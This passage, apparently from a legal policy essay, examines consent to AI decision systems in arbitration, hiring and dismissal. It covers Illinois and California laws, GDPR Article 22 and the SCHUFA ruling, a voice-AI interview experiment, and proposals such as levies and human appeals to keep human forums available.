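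The delegation rule is therefore safest if judges read it narrowly. If it only stopped arbitrators from signing drafts they had not really considered, it would require no more than Horton and Evans think the FAA already requires, so the two laws would not conflict. In 2025 the California Supreme Court saved the state's deadline for paying arbitrators by interpreting it leniently, and it could save this rule the same way. But a narrow reading of SB 574 would leave the AAA's present service largely unchanged.

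The wording of SB 574 also has a gap where a state's power may be greatest. If Horton is right that the FAA does not protect awards made by software alone, California could ban them from consumer contracts without any risk of pre-emption. But SB 574 bars "an arbitrator" from delegating. A company whose clause appoints a program from the start could argue that no arbitrator has delegated anything, because the contract never called for a human arbitrator.

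## Consent to automated decisions in hiring and at work

A building contractor that turns down the AAA's AI Arbitrator still gets a ruling under the ordinary procedure, but a job applicant who turns down an employer's software has no alternative unless the employer or a law provides one. American employers seldom need anyone's permission to use software to rank applications or flag staff for discipline. Some laws require consent and some company forms request it, but how meaningful that consent is depends mainly on what happens to people who refuse.

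### Illinois and the recorded interview

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* has applied since January 2020 to employers that ask applicants to record video interviews and then use AI to analyse them. Suppose Denise, the box packer whose claim no lawyer would take, applies to a warehouse in Illinois. Under section 5 (*820 ILCS 42/5*), the warehouse must tell her before the interview that AI may analyse her video, explain how the software works and what general types of characteristics it uses to judge people, and get her consent. Without her consent, it may not use AI to evaluate her.

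The Act does not require the warehouse to offer Denise an alternative. If she refuses, a manager could watch the recording or phone her, but could also move on to the next application, and she would know only that nobody had replied. The law therefore does well on the test of knowledge, but it leaves the employer to decide whether she has an alternative and whether refusing rules her out for the job.

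The Act sets no penalty for employers that ignore it. Since 2022, employers that rely on the software alone to decide who gets an in-person interview have had to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who were selected and those who were not. These reports may help the state spot discrimination, but employers do not have to report how many applicants refused the software or what happened to them.

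### Sign or stop driving

In February 2021 Amazon announced that it would install cameras in its delivery vans, with Netradyne software that can detect distracted driving. The drivers work for small firms that deliver parcels under contract to Amazon. A month later, Vice's *Amazon Delivery Drivers Forced to Sign 'Biometric Consent' Form or Lose Job* (2021) reported that drivers had been given consent forms to sign. Biometric Update's *Amazon sends thousands of US drivers biometric monitoring consent forms* put the number of drivers at about 75,000.

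The form was fairly informative. Slashdot (2021) reproduced a passage explaining that the camera would use drivers' photographs to confirm their identity and that the system would track speed, braking, turns and following distance. The passage also stated that drivers consented to this "as a condition of" delivering packages for Amazon. Common Dreams (2021) reported that drivers who had not consented by the end of the week would lose their jobs. It quoted a union campaign's view that they could only "comply with this gross violation of privacy or be unable to pay rent".

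Like the Epic Systems staff who were emailed an arbitration agreement, these drivers already had the job when they received the new term. They probably understood it better than most people understand an arbitration clause, but this did not help them refuse.

Some laws accept consent of this kind. A separate Illinois statute on biometric data, passed in 2008, requires a private company to obtain a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face. In employment, that release can be "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". An Illinois employer can therefore satisfy the consent requirement by threatening to dismiss anyone who refuses to sign.

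Amazon presented the cameras as a safety measure, and there is a good argument against making safety equipment optional. The drivers most likely to refuse a camera may be the ones who drive badly, and other people on the road did not agree to that risk. But this argument supports a compulsory rule, which the company would have to defend on its merits. Asking drivers for a signature they cannot withhold adds nothing to road safety and mainly gives the company a document to produce if a driver sues.

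### An interview with a real alternative

Employers can object that if they had to offer a human alternative, everyone would ask for it and the software would serve no purpose. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested a similar claim in *Voice AI in Firms*, working with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month.

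Between 7 March and 7 June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned these to three groups. A human recruiter interviewed the first group, an AI voice agent interviewed the second by phone, and the third could choose between the two. The agent asked the same questions as the recruiters and identified itself as AI at the start. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer, and the agent told applicants this.

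| Interviewer | Applications | Received an offer | Started the job | Still employed after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiter | 13,557 | 8.70% | 5.63% | 4.62% |
| AI voice agent | 40,103 | 9.73% | 6.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group received about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants than the human group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiters hired anyone they judged good enough instead of filling a fixed number of places, so the extra offers did not come at the expense of other applicants. Yet 61 per cent of the company's recruiters surveyed had predicted that the AI interviews would be of lower quality.

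The most likely reason for the difference is that the agent covered more topics, averaging 6.8 per interview against 5.5 for human recruiters. Recruiters may also have been more generous to people they had not interviewed themselves, since they gave those applicants fewer low scores. But if they had only lowered their standards, more of the new staff should have left. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60 per cent of the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57 per cent of the human group. A revised version, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), also reports that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

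In the third group, 78 per cent chose the AI agent. The company could therefore have offered every applicant the choice of a human interviewer and still automated more than three-quarters of the interviews. This is the best evidence that offering a real alternative need not be ruinously expensive, though it comes from one company and one kind of job. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which had no role in the analysis.

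The choice was also better than most of those described so far. Applicants knew that they would be speaking to AI, could choose a human recruiter for the same job, and lost nothing by refusing. But PSG did not present the two options evenly. Applicants received the choice with their invitation, and if they did not answer in time, the AI agent called them, explained how it worked, and asked whom they wanted to speak to. PSG's reason was that most applicants had met human recruiters but had never dealt with a voice agent. That is sensible, but it meant that some applicants had to tell the AI agent itself whether they wanted to talk to it. The quarter of applicants who came to an office in person may have felt the opposite pressure, because a human recruiter asked them.

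Applicants also chose only who would ask the questions. A human made the hiring decision either way, so an employer can infer little from the 78 per cent figure about how many people would agree to let software reject them.

In the group with no choice, applicants refused to go on talking to an AI in about 5 per cent of the AI interviews. When other applicants could choose, 22 per cent picked a human. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because one counts interviews with transcripts and the other counts applicants. Some people who disliked the idea of an AI interview may also never have picked up the phone. Even so, it seems that most applicants who would have preferred a human went ahead with the AI when they had no choice. A 95 per cent completion rate would therefore not show that 95 per cent of applicants wanted an AI interview.

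### When the choice becomes evidence

On average, applicants who chose the AI agent had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a human. A recruiter who knows this could treat choosing the AI as a bad sign. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up study in which Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi used the experiment's data to model what would happen next.

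If firms ignore which interviewer applicants choose, applicants gain, because each picks the one who makes them look better, and firms make more bad hires. If firms take the choice into account without applicants knowing, firms and strong applicants gain and weak applicants lose. If everyone knows the choice counts, weak applicants are still worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

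These results come from a model, and PSG did not run its hiring this way. For remote applicants, who made up three-quarters of the total, its recruiters could see that an AI had conducted the interview but not whether the applicant had asked for it. The results suggest that an employer can penalize a choice without announcing or even intending a penalty, simply because a recruiter notices a pattern. The federal courts guard against a similar problem by keeping secret who refused a magistrate judge.

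### The European rule: no, unless

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, starts from the position that software alone should not make important decisions about people. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or similarly significant effects on a person, such as rejection for a job. It allows these decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

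Suppose Denise applies to a warehouse near Frankfurt that wants software to reject the weakest half of its applicants. If the warehouse relies on her consent, it must ask her clearly and be able to prove that she agreed. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, so the warehouse could not use the method by which Uber's drivers and Discover's cardholders accepted arbitration. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, Denise can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

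Her consent must also be freely given. Article 7 requires "utmost account" to be taken of whether a contract depends on consent to data processing that it does not need. The regulation's preamble adds that consent should not be a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance of power. In 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, concluded that workers can rarely refuse their employer without fear of the consequences, so employers should not rely on consent for most uses of data at work.

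The Board does not entirely rule out valid consent from employees. Its example is an employer that lets a film crew into part of an office and asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear. Those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming. The consent of those who agree is valid because they would have lost nothing by refusing. By that standard, Amazon's form would not have produced valid consent. A European employer could still try to justify safety cameras on another legal ground, such as its legitimate interests, but it would have to show that the cameras were necessary and proportionate.

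The Frankfurt warehouse would probably rely on the contract exception instead. In guidance adopted in 2018, European regulators interpreted this exception narrowly, treating automation as unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work. But they gave the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post, which may be unable to draw up a shortlist without first using software to remove irrelevant applications. Denise could then be rejected by software without ever having agreed to an automated decision.

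Under both the consent and the contract exceptions, she keeps the right to have a person intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision, regardless of how she entered the process.

### Who decides when a bank follows a score

Employers often buy scores from other companies, which can argue that they only supply a number and do not make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency.

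A woman whom the judgment calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a negative assessment. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in outline, but kept the weight of each factor secret. When the data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint, she went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score was itself an automated decision.

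The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the bank would not know how the agency had worked out the score and the agency would not have to explain it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

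For Denise, the ruling means the warehouse cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a manager click "reject" under a score from an outside supplier. The ruling's reach is less clear because the Court did not define "draws strongly". A manager who follows the software in 70 per cent of cases is harder to classify than a bank that almost always does.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new text would list the situations in which companies may use solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. More importantly, companies could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The warehouse near Frankfurt would no longer need tens of thousands of applications to justify using its software. The proposal keeps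 both consent as a separate ground and the right to human intervention. It can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text.

### The Californian rule: yes, unless

California's consumer privacy regulations, by contrast, let businesses use automated decision-making technology by default for important decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, but give people a right to opt out. The rules protect job applicants, employees and contractors as well as customers. They apply mainly to businesses that have more than about $26 million in yearly revenue or handle large amounts of personal data. The state approved the regulations in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

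If Denise applied to a large warehouse in Fresno, the company would have to notify her before using the software, explain how it works, and describe how the company would make its decision if she opted out. The company could not retaliate against her for opting out. She would formally have the alternative that Illinois did not guarantee.

The exceptions remove much of this. First, the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company need not offer an opt-out if a manager knows how to interpret the score, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the outcome. This test is narrower than the one in the SCHUFA case, which depends on how heavily the decision-maker relied on the score in practice.

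A company can also avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must understand the software's output, consider any information the person sends in, and be able to overturn the decision. Another exception applies to hiring if the company uses the software only to assess how well someone would do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Similar terms cover software that assigns work or sets pay. A company that meets this exception does not have to offer Denise an opt-out or an appeal under these rules.

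The appeal exception has some merit. As with a post-dispute agreement, Denise would already know the result when she made her choice, so she would have a reason to act. Victor Washington, who lost his right to a district judge after he didn't return a form, might have done better under a system that let him object afterwards.

But an appeal lets the software decide first and is much cheaper for the company, so most companies that do not already fall under another exception will probably prefer to offer one. Suppose the Fresno warehouse has 10,000 applicants. If it offers an opt-out and 22 per cent ask for a human, as in the Philippines, its staff must assess 2,200 people. If it offers an appeal instead, and one in fifty of 5,000 rejected applicants uses it, they must assess 100. The real appeal rate could be higher, but a rejected applicant seldom knows whether the software misjudged her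 or others were better. By the time a human reads her appeal, the warehouse may have filled the job.

### The No Robo Bosses bills

California's legislature also tried to limit automated decisions at work without relying on workers' consent. In 2025 it passed Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 7 (SB 7), the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and required them to tell staff in advance which systems they used. According to a legislative analysis, employers would also have had to tell job applicants, on receiving their applications, if they used such a system to make hiring decisions. Earlier versions gave workers a right to appeal against an automated decision, but legislators removed it before the final vote, according to *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, a note from Fisher Phillips,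 a law firm that represents employers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He shared McNerney's concerns but considered the proposed rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He also wanted to see first how well the privacy regulations that the state had approved a few weeks earlier would work.

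McNerney returned in 2026 with Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), which dropped the advance notice requirement that Newsom had objected to (Fisher Phillips, *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings*, 2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027 (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). No other American state bans employers from relying solely on software for these decisions, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

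Unions wanted Newsom to sign nine AI bills, including this one, and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven, according to Johnson (2026), *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. Another of the new laws forbids employers to predict workers' emotional states from biometric data, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Like the unions, the car dealers who won an exemption from the FAA in 2002 were organised enough to make politicians want to please them.

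Suppose Denise gets the job in Fresno, and in 2028 the warehouse's software identifies her as one of the slowest packers and recommends dismissal. Under SB 947, the company cannot dismiss her on that recommendation alone. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a guide for employers, explains that if the company relies primarily on the software, a person must check the recommendation against other evidence, such as her supervisor's evaluations, her work and interviews with witnesses. If that person cannot corroborate the recommendation, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the company may not rely on it.

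When the company dismisses her, it must tell her that it relied primarily on the software and that a human reviewed the result. It must also give her someone to contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the software used.

None of this depends on what Denise signed when she joined. The Act provides for a waiver only in a union's collective agreement, which must expressly mention the waiver and include certain terms on pay, conditions and AI. Unlike a new recruit given a form to sign, a union can bargain for something in return for the waiver.

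The protection still depends heavily on how the employer describes what it did. Only an employer that relied "primarily" on the software has to check its output and notify the worker. SB 7 drew the same distinction, and Fisher Phillips observed that there was no clear guidance on where "primarily" ends and "solely" begins. The line between "primarily" and lesser reliance matters just as much, because a company that describes the score as one factor among several will conclude that it owes Denise no notice, and without one she may never learn that there was a score.

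Legislators also weakened the bill's enforcement before it passed. An early version would have let workers sue for damages, but the final Act leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. One advantage of public enforcement is that an arbitration clause binds only those who agreed to it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing his employer. By the same logic, Denise's clause should not stop a California prosecutor, but she would depend on an official with many other cases deciding to pursue hers.

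The other change is in who is protected. Earlier versions protected any "worker" and covered "deactivation", the term delivery and taxi apps use for cutting off a driver's account. The final version protects an "employee" against discipline and termination. That probably leaves out the couriers and drivers whom the apps treat as independent contractors, though software manages their work more closely than almost anyone's. By contrast, a 2024 EU directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, whether or not the worker is an employee. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

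## Rules that would keep AI decision systems optional

California's dismissal law and the EU's platform directive protect workers regardless of what they have signed. Legislatures could go further and bar software from disputes altogether, but some people would then lose the only forum they can afford, which is the main reason to allow AI adjudication by consent.

### The case for starting with consent

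Denise, the box packer, has a $6,760 wage claim that no lawyer will take. Suppose a program would decide it within a week for $150. If she can refuse the program and keep her right to sue, the offer gives her another option. Others can learn from her experience before deciding, and no court has to adopt untested software for everyone. Even Horton, a critic of forced arbitration, thinks AI might give thousands of people with similar claims the kind of relief a class action offers, without the fees that companies now fight.

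In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh expected businesses to agree to AI arbitration long before the public would let courts impose AI judges on anyone. Expert evaluators would compare a program's written opinions with those of human judges without knowing which were which, and the program would pass if it did as well as the average judge. For consumer disputes, a consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results before endorsing a program. Volokh also thought that AI judges in public courts would need constitutional changes. He expected that public support for these changes would probably grow out of long experience with AI arbitrators and legal assistants, so in his account voluntary use is partly preparation for compulsory use.

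Sir Geoffrey Vos, until recently the senior civil judge in England and Wales, puts more weight on consent. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, given in Sydney in August, Vos (2026) argued that courts should not impose machine-made decisions on anyone who has not given fully informed consent. He had no objection in principle to competent businesses choosing them. He pointed out that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of them reportedly without human intervention, although sellers must accept that process to use the site.

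The English courts are more cautious for now. In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* limited AI to uses that "support but not replace" judicial decision-making. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that a judge must review, verify and approve every output. The statement came from Sir Colin Birss, who was due to succeed Vos in November.

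A voluntary trial of an AI decision system can mislead because the people who volunteer may differ from those who refuse. The two groups did differ in PSG's hiring experiment in the Philippines, which gave a fair comparison only because the researchers had also assigned applicants at random. An AI forum could make a fair comparison by asking willing parties to let a random draw determine whether the program or a human decides their case.

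Vos also doubts that the voluntary stage will last. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), a lecture given in Edinburgh in April, he predicted that machines would at first decide routine cases only if the parties agreed, but that acceptance "will rapidly become automatic" because machines are quicker and cheaper. In June, in *AI in Arbitration* (2026), he expected that "money will probably prevail" in arbitration too. Nobody loses anything if everyone accepts because they prefer the machine, but people may also accept because the human forum has become too expensive.

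### How the human alternative can disappear

Phone companies made arbitration compulsory by writing it into their contracts, but an AI forum can become compulsory without such a clause if it draws away the cases that keep the human forum affordable.

Suppose a human forum spends $1,000,000 a year on offices, staff and systems, however many cases it hears. Each case costs another $400 for the arbitrator's time. The forum has no subsidy, so its fees have to cover all of these costs. An AI forum then opens and charges $150 per case.

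| Cases a year in the human forum | Fixed costs per case | Fee | Extra cost of choosing a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | $500 | $350 |
| 4,000 | $250 | $650 | $500 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,400 | $1,250 |

When 6,000 people switch to save $350, the human forum must charge the remaining 4,000 people $650. Some who would have paid $500 for a human will not pay $650, so they leave too. When only 1,000 are left, the fee is $1,400. Denise could reasonably have spent $500 to pursue $6,760, but $1,400 is more than a fifth of her claim. All 9,000 people left freely, and nobody punished those who stayed. The fee rose because each person who left had been paying $100 towards the fixed costs, which the remaining users then had to cover.

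In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, the founders of the start-up Arbitrus, offer to cut the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000 and predict that private AI adjudication will "gradually outcompete standard public judiciaries". They are promoting their own product, and public courts are not funded by fees alone. *Against whatever this is* (2025), a reply on the legal blog Letters Blogatory, does not object in principle to two sophisticated businesses using such a system. It sees the real issue as the consent of parties who do not understand what they are agreeing to.

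*Unraveling Privacy* (2011), by the law professor Scott Peppet, describes a related process in which people give up information voluntarily until nobody can practically withhold it. For example, an insurer might cover four drivers whose accidents will cost it $200, $400, $600 and $800 a year. It cannot tell them apart, so it charges each $500. It then offers a price based on data from a device in the car. The two safest drivers accept because they will pay less. The insurer now knows that the other two cost $700 on average and raises their price, so the $600 driver accepts as well. The last driver can still refuse the device, but the insurer will learn as much from the refusal as it would from the data.

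In Peppet's process, refusing reveals something about the person who refuses, while in the forum example it only costs more. In both, each person who accepts makes refusal worse for the others, so asking each person for consent cannot keep acceptance voluntary.

Both examples depend on assumptions that may fail. Drivers' choices unravel only if the insurer can see who refused, can trust the data and concludes that those who refused are riskier. The human forum's fee rises so sharply because its fixed costs never shrink. If the forum could cut them to $250,000 when it had 1,000 cases left, its fee would be $650. But the simplest cases would probably leave first, so the average remaining case might need more than $400 of an arbitrator's time. Taxpayers cover much of the cost of public courts, so fees there need not rise. A legislature could still cut the number of judges as cases fell, and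 people who wanted a human might then wait longer.

### When people choose, and who finds out

The simplest safeguard is to let people agree to an AI decision only after a dispute has arisen. Congress gave car dealers this protection from arbitration clauses in 2002. David Evans's article in Full Court Press's robotics and AI journal proposes six elements for a federal law on AI arbitration, the first of which is consent. Parties would have to agree specifically to a decision by a program, after clear disclosure, and a standard-form clause would not be enough. But Evans does not say when they must agree, so a phone company could still ask Ruth to sign a separate consent page on the day she opened her account.

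Estreicher's objection applies here, because the side that expects to do better elsewhere will refuse to agree. The AAA seeks agreement to use its AI Arbitrator after a case is filed, and the system had issued no award four months after its launch. The people hurt would mainly be those like Denise, whose employers would decline.

A rule that bound only the company in advance would reduce this cost, though Estreicher would expect employers to stop offering arbitration. AI weakens the half of his argument that concerns expense, because a $150 hearing is far cheaper to promise than one with a $1,900 filing fee like DoorDash's. Employers would still want to keep large claims away from juries, so some would offer nothing. Their workers would at least find lawyers more easily. Horton cites research in which employment lawyers took on 19 per cent of potential clients who were free to sue and 11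 per cent of those who had to arbitrate.

People also need to be able to refuse an AI system without a penalty, as litigants can refuse a magistrate judge. Amazon's delivery drivers did not have that choice with the camera consent form. Higher prices for human hearings are a harder case. If a human hearing costs $350 more to provide than an AI one, charging the same for both makes people who choose AI subsidize those who choose a human. A rule could limit the difference in price to the difference in cost, though a regulator would then have to audit the provider's accounts. Even this limit would not stop the human forum from decaying. In the example, the forum decays even though every fee, including the $1,400 one, exactly matches its costs.

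Where refusal might count against someone, the decision-maker should not know who refused, as in the federal courts' system for magistrate judges. This would also stop choices from unravelling in the way Peppet described. The best objection is that hiding the choice would lead employers to make more bad hires, as happened to firms that ignored applicants' choices in the model that Jabarian and Reshidi built on PSG's data. Strong applicants would also lose a chance to stand out. Hiding it would also be hard in a small firm, where the manager who arranges the interviews also decides whom to hire.

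### Rules that a company cannot rewrite

A provider can remove protections from its own rules whenever it wants. The AAA could drop the contractor's right to refuse AI as easily as it cut its fees for mass filings. Protections set by statute are harder to remove. Vos wants careful debate and then legislation before any court replaces human decisions. Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, also thinks the people, and taxpayers in particular, should decide the issue rather than judges. Briggs (2026) urged lawyers to work out what humans contribute to the rule of law, and how to preserve it, "before it is too late".

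But a legislature can also make a forum compulsory, as British Columbia's did, or leave a gap in the protection. Since February 2026, people in the UK who are subject to a significant decision made solely by software have had the right to be told about it, respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. Samiul Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result. A public body can therefore avoid them by adding a reviewer who is meaningfully involved, and the person affected may never learn what the software recommended. A statute could instead base the rights on how much the software influenced the decision, as the EU's top court did for credit scores. The drawback would be more notices, more requests for review and more arguments about how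 much influence is enough.

A statute could also prevent arrangements in which one side chooses and pays the provider, as lenders did with the National Arbitration Forum and Live Nation did with New Era. The company could instead pay a fixed sum per case into a common fund, and a public office could assign each case at random to an approved provider. The company would pay because people with small claims will not file if they owe half the fee. Companies could no longer shop for a cheaper or quicker provider, and the public office would become a target for lobbying.

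Volokh's test cases offer a partial alternative that works better for software than for people. A consumer group can run the same 1,000 files through a program, but an arbitrator deciding them all would tire or remember earlier files. The group would have to repeat the test after every update and keep the files secret so that nobody could tune the program to pass.

Even a program that passed might favour repeat players. Horton warns that a neutral system can still produce skewed results. A company that sends thousands of cases to one program can learn which arguments work, while Ruth has only one case.

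### What providers should publish

A law like California's, which revealed the Forum's results, should require AI forums to disclose the number of cases, who filed them, the amounts claimed and awarded, and how long each case took. Companies will object that these figures mislead, and the 94 per cent win rate at the Forum shows that they can. AI forums should therefore publish more, including whether the other side responded.

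Where a person signs the award, providers should also publish how often that person changed the result of the AI's draft. Vos thinks a judge who receives 1,000 decisions will inevitably end up approving the machine's recommendations. But arbitrators who know that outsiders count their changes may make pointless ones. To discourage this, the provider should count only changes to who wins or the amount awarded, and publish the typical review time.

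It could also mix drafts containing planted errors in with the real ones and report how many errors the reviewers caught, as long as it withdrew the planted drafts before any went out as awards. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contained planted errors and each took half an hour to review at $300 an hour, the test would cost $7,500 in reviewers' time. The details of a small dispute can identify people even without names, so some would have to stay private.

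### Paying to keep a human forum open

None of these rules would keep the human forum open if too few people used it, but in the example, a levy of $100 on each AI case would. Each person who switches to the AI forum stops contributing $100 to the human forum's fixed costs, and the levy replaces that $100. The human fee would therefore stay at $500 whether 4,000 people used the forum or 1,000. The AI forum would charge $250, still half the human fee. The levy could be lower if cheap AI hearings also attracted people who would never have paid $500.

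A guarantee of a usable alternative would need to set a maximum waiting time as well as a maximum fee, since people may face a long wait, as they can for a district judge in Colorado.

AI users would object that they are paying for a service they chose not to use, and perhaps for a worse one. The strongest support for that objection is *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the American law professor Aziz Huq. Huq considers several possible grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy, the chance to take part, and the need for reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. Human decision-makers also make mistakes and hide their reasons. Horton summarises Huq's conclusion as a right only to a decision by a "well-calibrated machine", roughly one whose predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

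Huq was writing mainly about decisions by the state, and his argument is strong against forcing everyone to use a human but weaker against keeping one available. Calibration is also harder to check in a dispute than in, say, a bail decision. If software predicts that 10 per cent of a group of defendants will miss their court dates, officials can later count how many did. No later event shows whether Ruth's contract allowed the $240 charge. The usual check is to compare the program's answer with those of competent people who studied the same file, so some people must keep deciding such cases. A small panel of experts could do that without a public forum, though, so this argument alone does not justify the whole levy.

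The rest of the case for paying the $100 levy depends on what people want from a hearing. Vos argues that people take much longer than machines to understand and accept a decision, and that justice depends on their confidence in the system as well as on the right result. If AI forums turn out to be more accurate and, after several years, almost nobody wants a human to decide, the case for the levy will be much weaker. A statute could require the legislature to review the levy at fixed intervals, using the published results.

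### A person who can correct the decision

Trying an AI forum is less risky if a human can correct its mistakes. Litigants can get a magistrate judge's mistakes corrected, but almost never an arbitrator's. Vos asks whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge, but does not answer.

Companies would object that appeals destroy the speed and finality that make AI attractive, and that a rich company could appeal every case it lost. The law could give only the individual the right to appeal, or make a company pay both sides' costs when it appeals. In the example, if people appealed 5 per cent of 9,000 AI decisions and each appeal cost $400, appeals would cost $180,000 in total, or $20 per AI case. The reviewer should decide the case from scratch, preferably before seeing the program's answer, since otherwise the reviewer may simply approve that answer.

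Under *Hall Street*, parties can agree to an appeal before another arbitrator, but they cannot contract for full review by a court. Full court review would require an act of Congress. Evans proposes that Congress let courts examine how the program worked and cancel awards for malfunction, systematic bias or processing failures. That would help Ruth if the software had lost her phone records, but it might not if the software had processed everything and misinterpreted her contract.

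### Congress or the states

Evans also proposes requiring programs to give reasons, testing them for bias, and assigning legal responsibility for their errors. He suggests reserving some disputes for humans, such as employment discrimination claims. This would have covered Robert Gilmer but not Ruth, and probably not Jacob Lewis, who sought unpaid overtime. His list does not address who picks the provider or whether a human forum remains available, so a system could satisfy all six elements and still leave people with no affordable alternative.

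Horton, who thinks the FAA does not cover decisions by software alone, would leave the rules to the states, so that each could learn from the others' results. He considers this a cautious start, because most state arbitration laws probably cover only human arbitrators too. About twenty states define an arbitrator as an "individual", so their legislators would have to vote to allow software arbitrators. Horton trusts them to do so if the benefits outweigh the risks, and notes that states have increasingly approved arbitration clauses in wills and trusts. Congress, by contrast, rejected or ignored more than 130 proposals to limit the FAA before it passed the 2022 law on harassment claims.

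Companies could weaken this plan by choosing the law of a permissive state. A state could loosen its rules on AI to attract their business, as Delaware loosened its banking law for lenders. A company could also keep a human to sign the awards. The FAA would then very probably override any state law that singles out arbitration by requiring consent after the dispute arises.

Most of these rules would therefore need an act of Congress to cover private arbitration. States have more freedom over forums they run, where they could hide refusals, publish outcomes and pay for human hearings without federal approval. Governments can also attach conditions to funding, as the agency that runs Medicare did when it stopped nursing homes from making arbitration a condition of admission. A state could refuse contracts to companies that give their customers no human option, though a company might argue that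 the FAA overrides this condition too.
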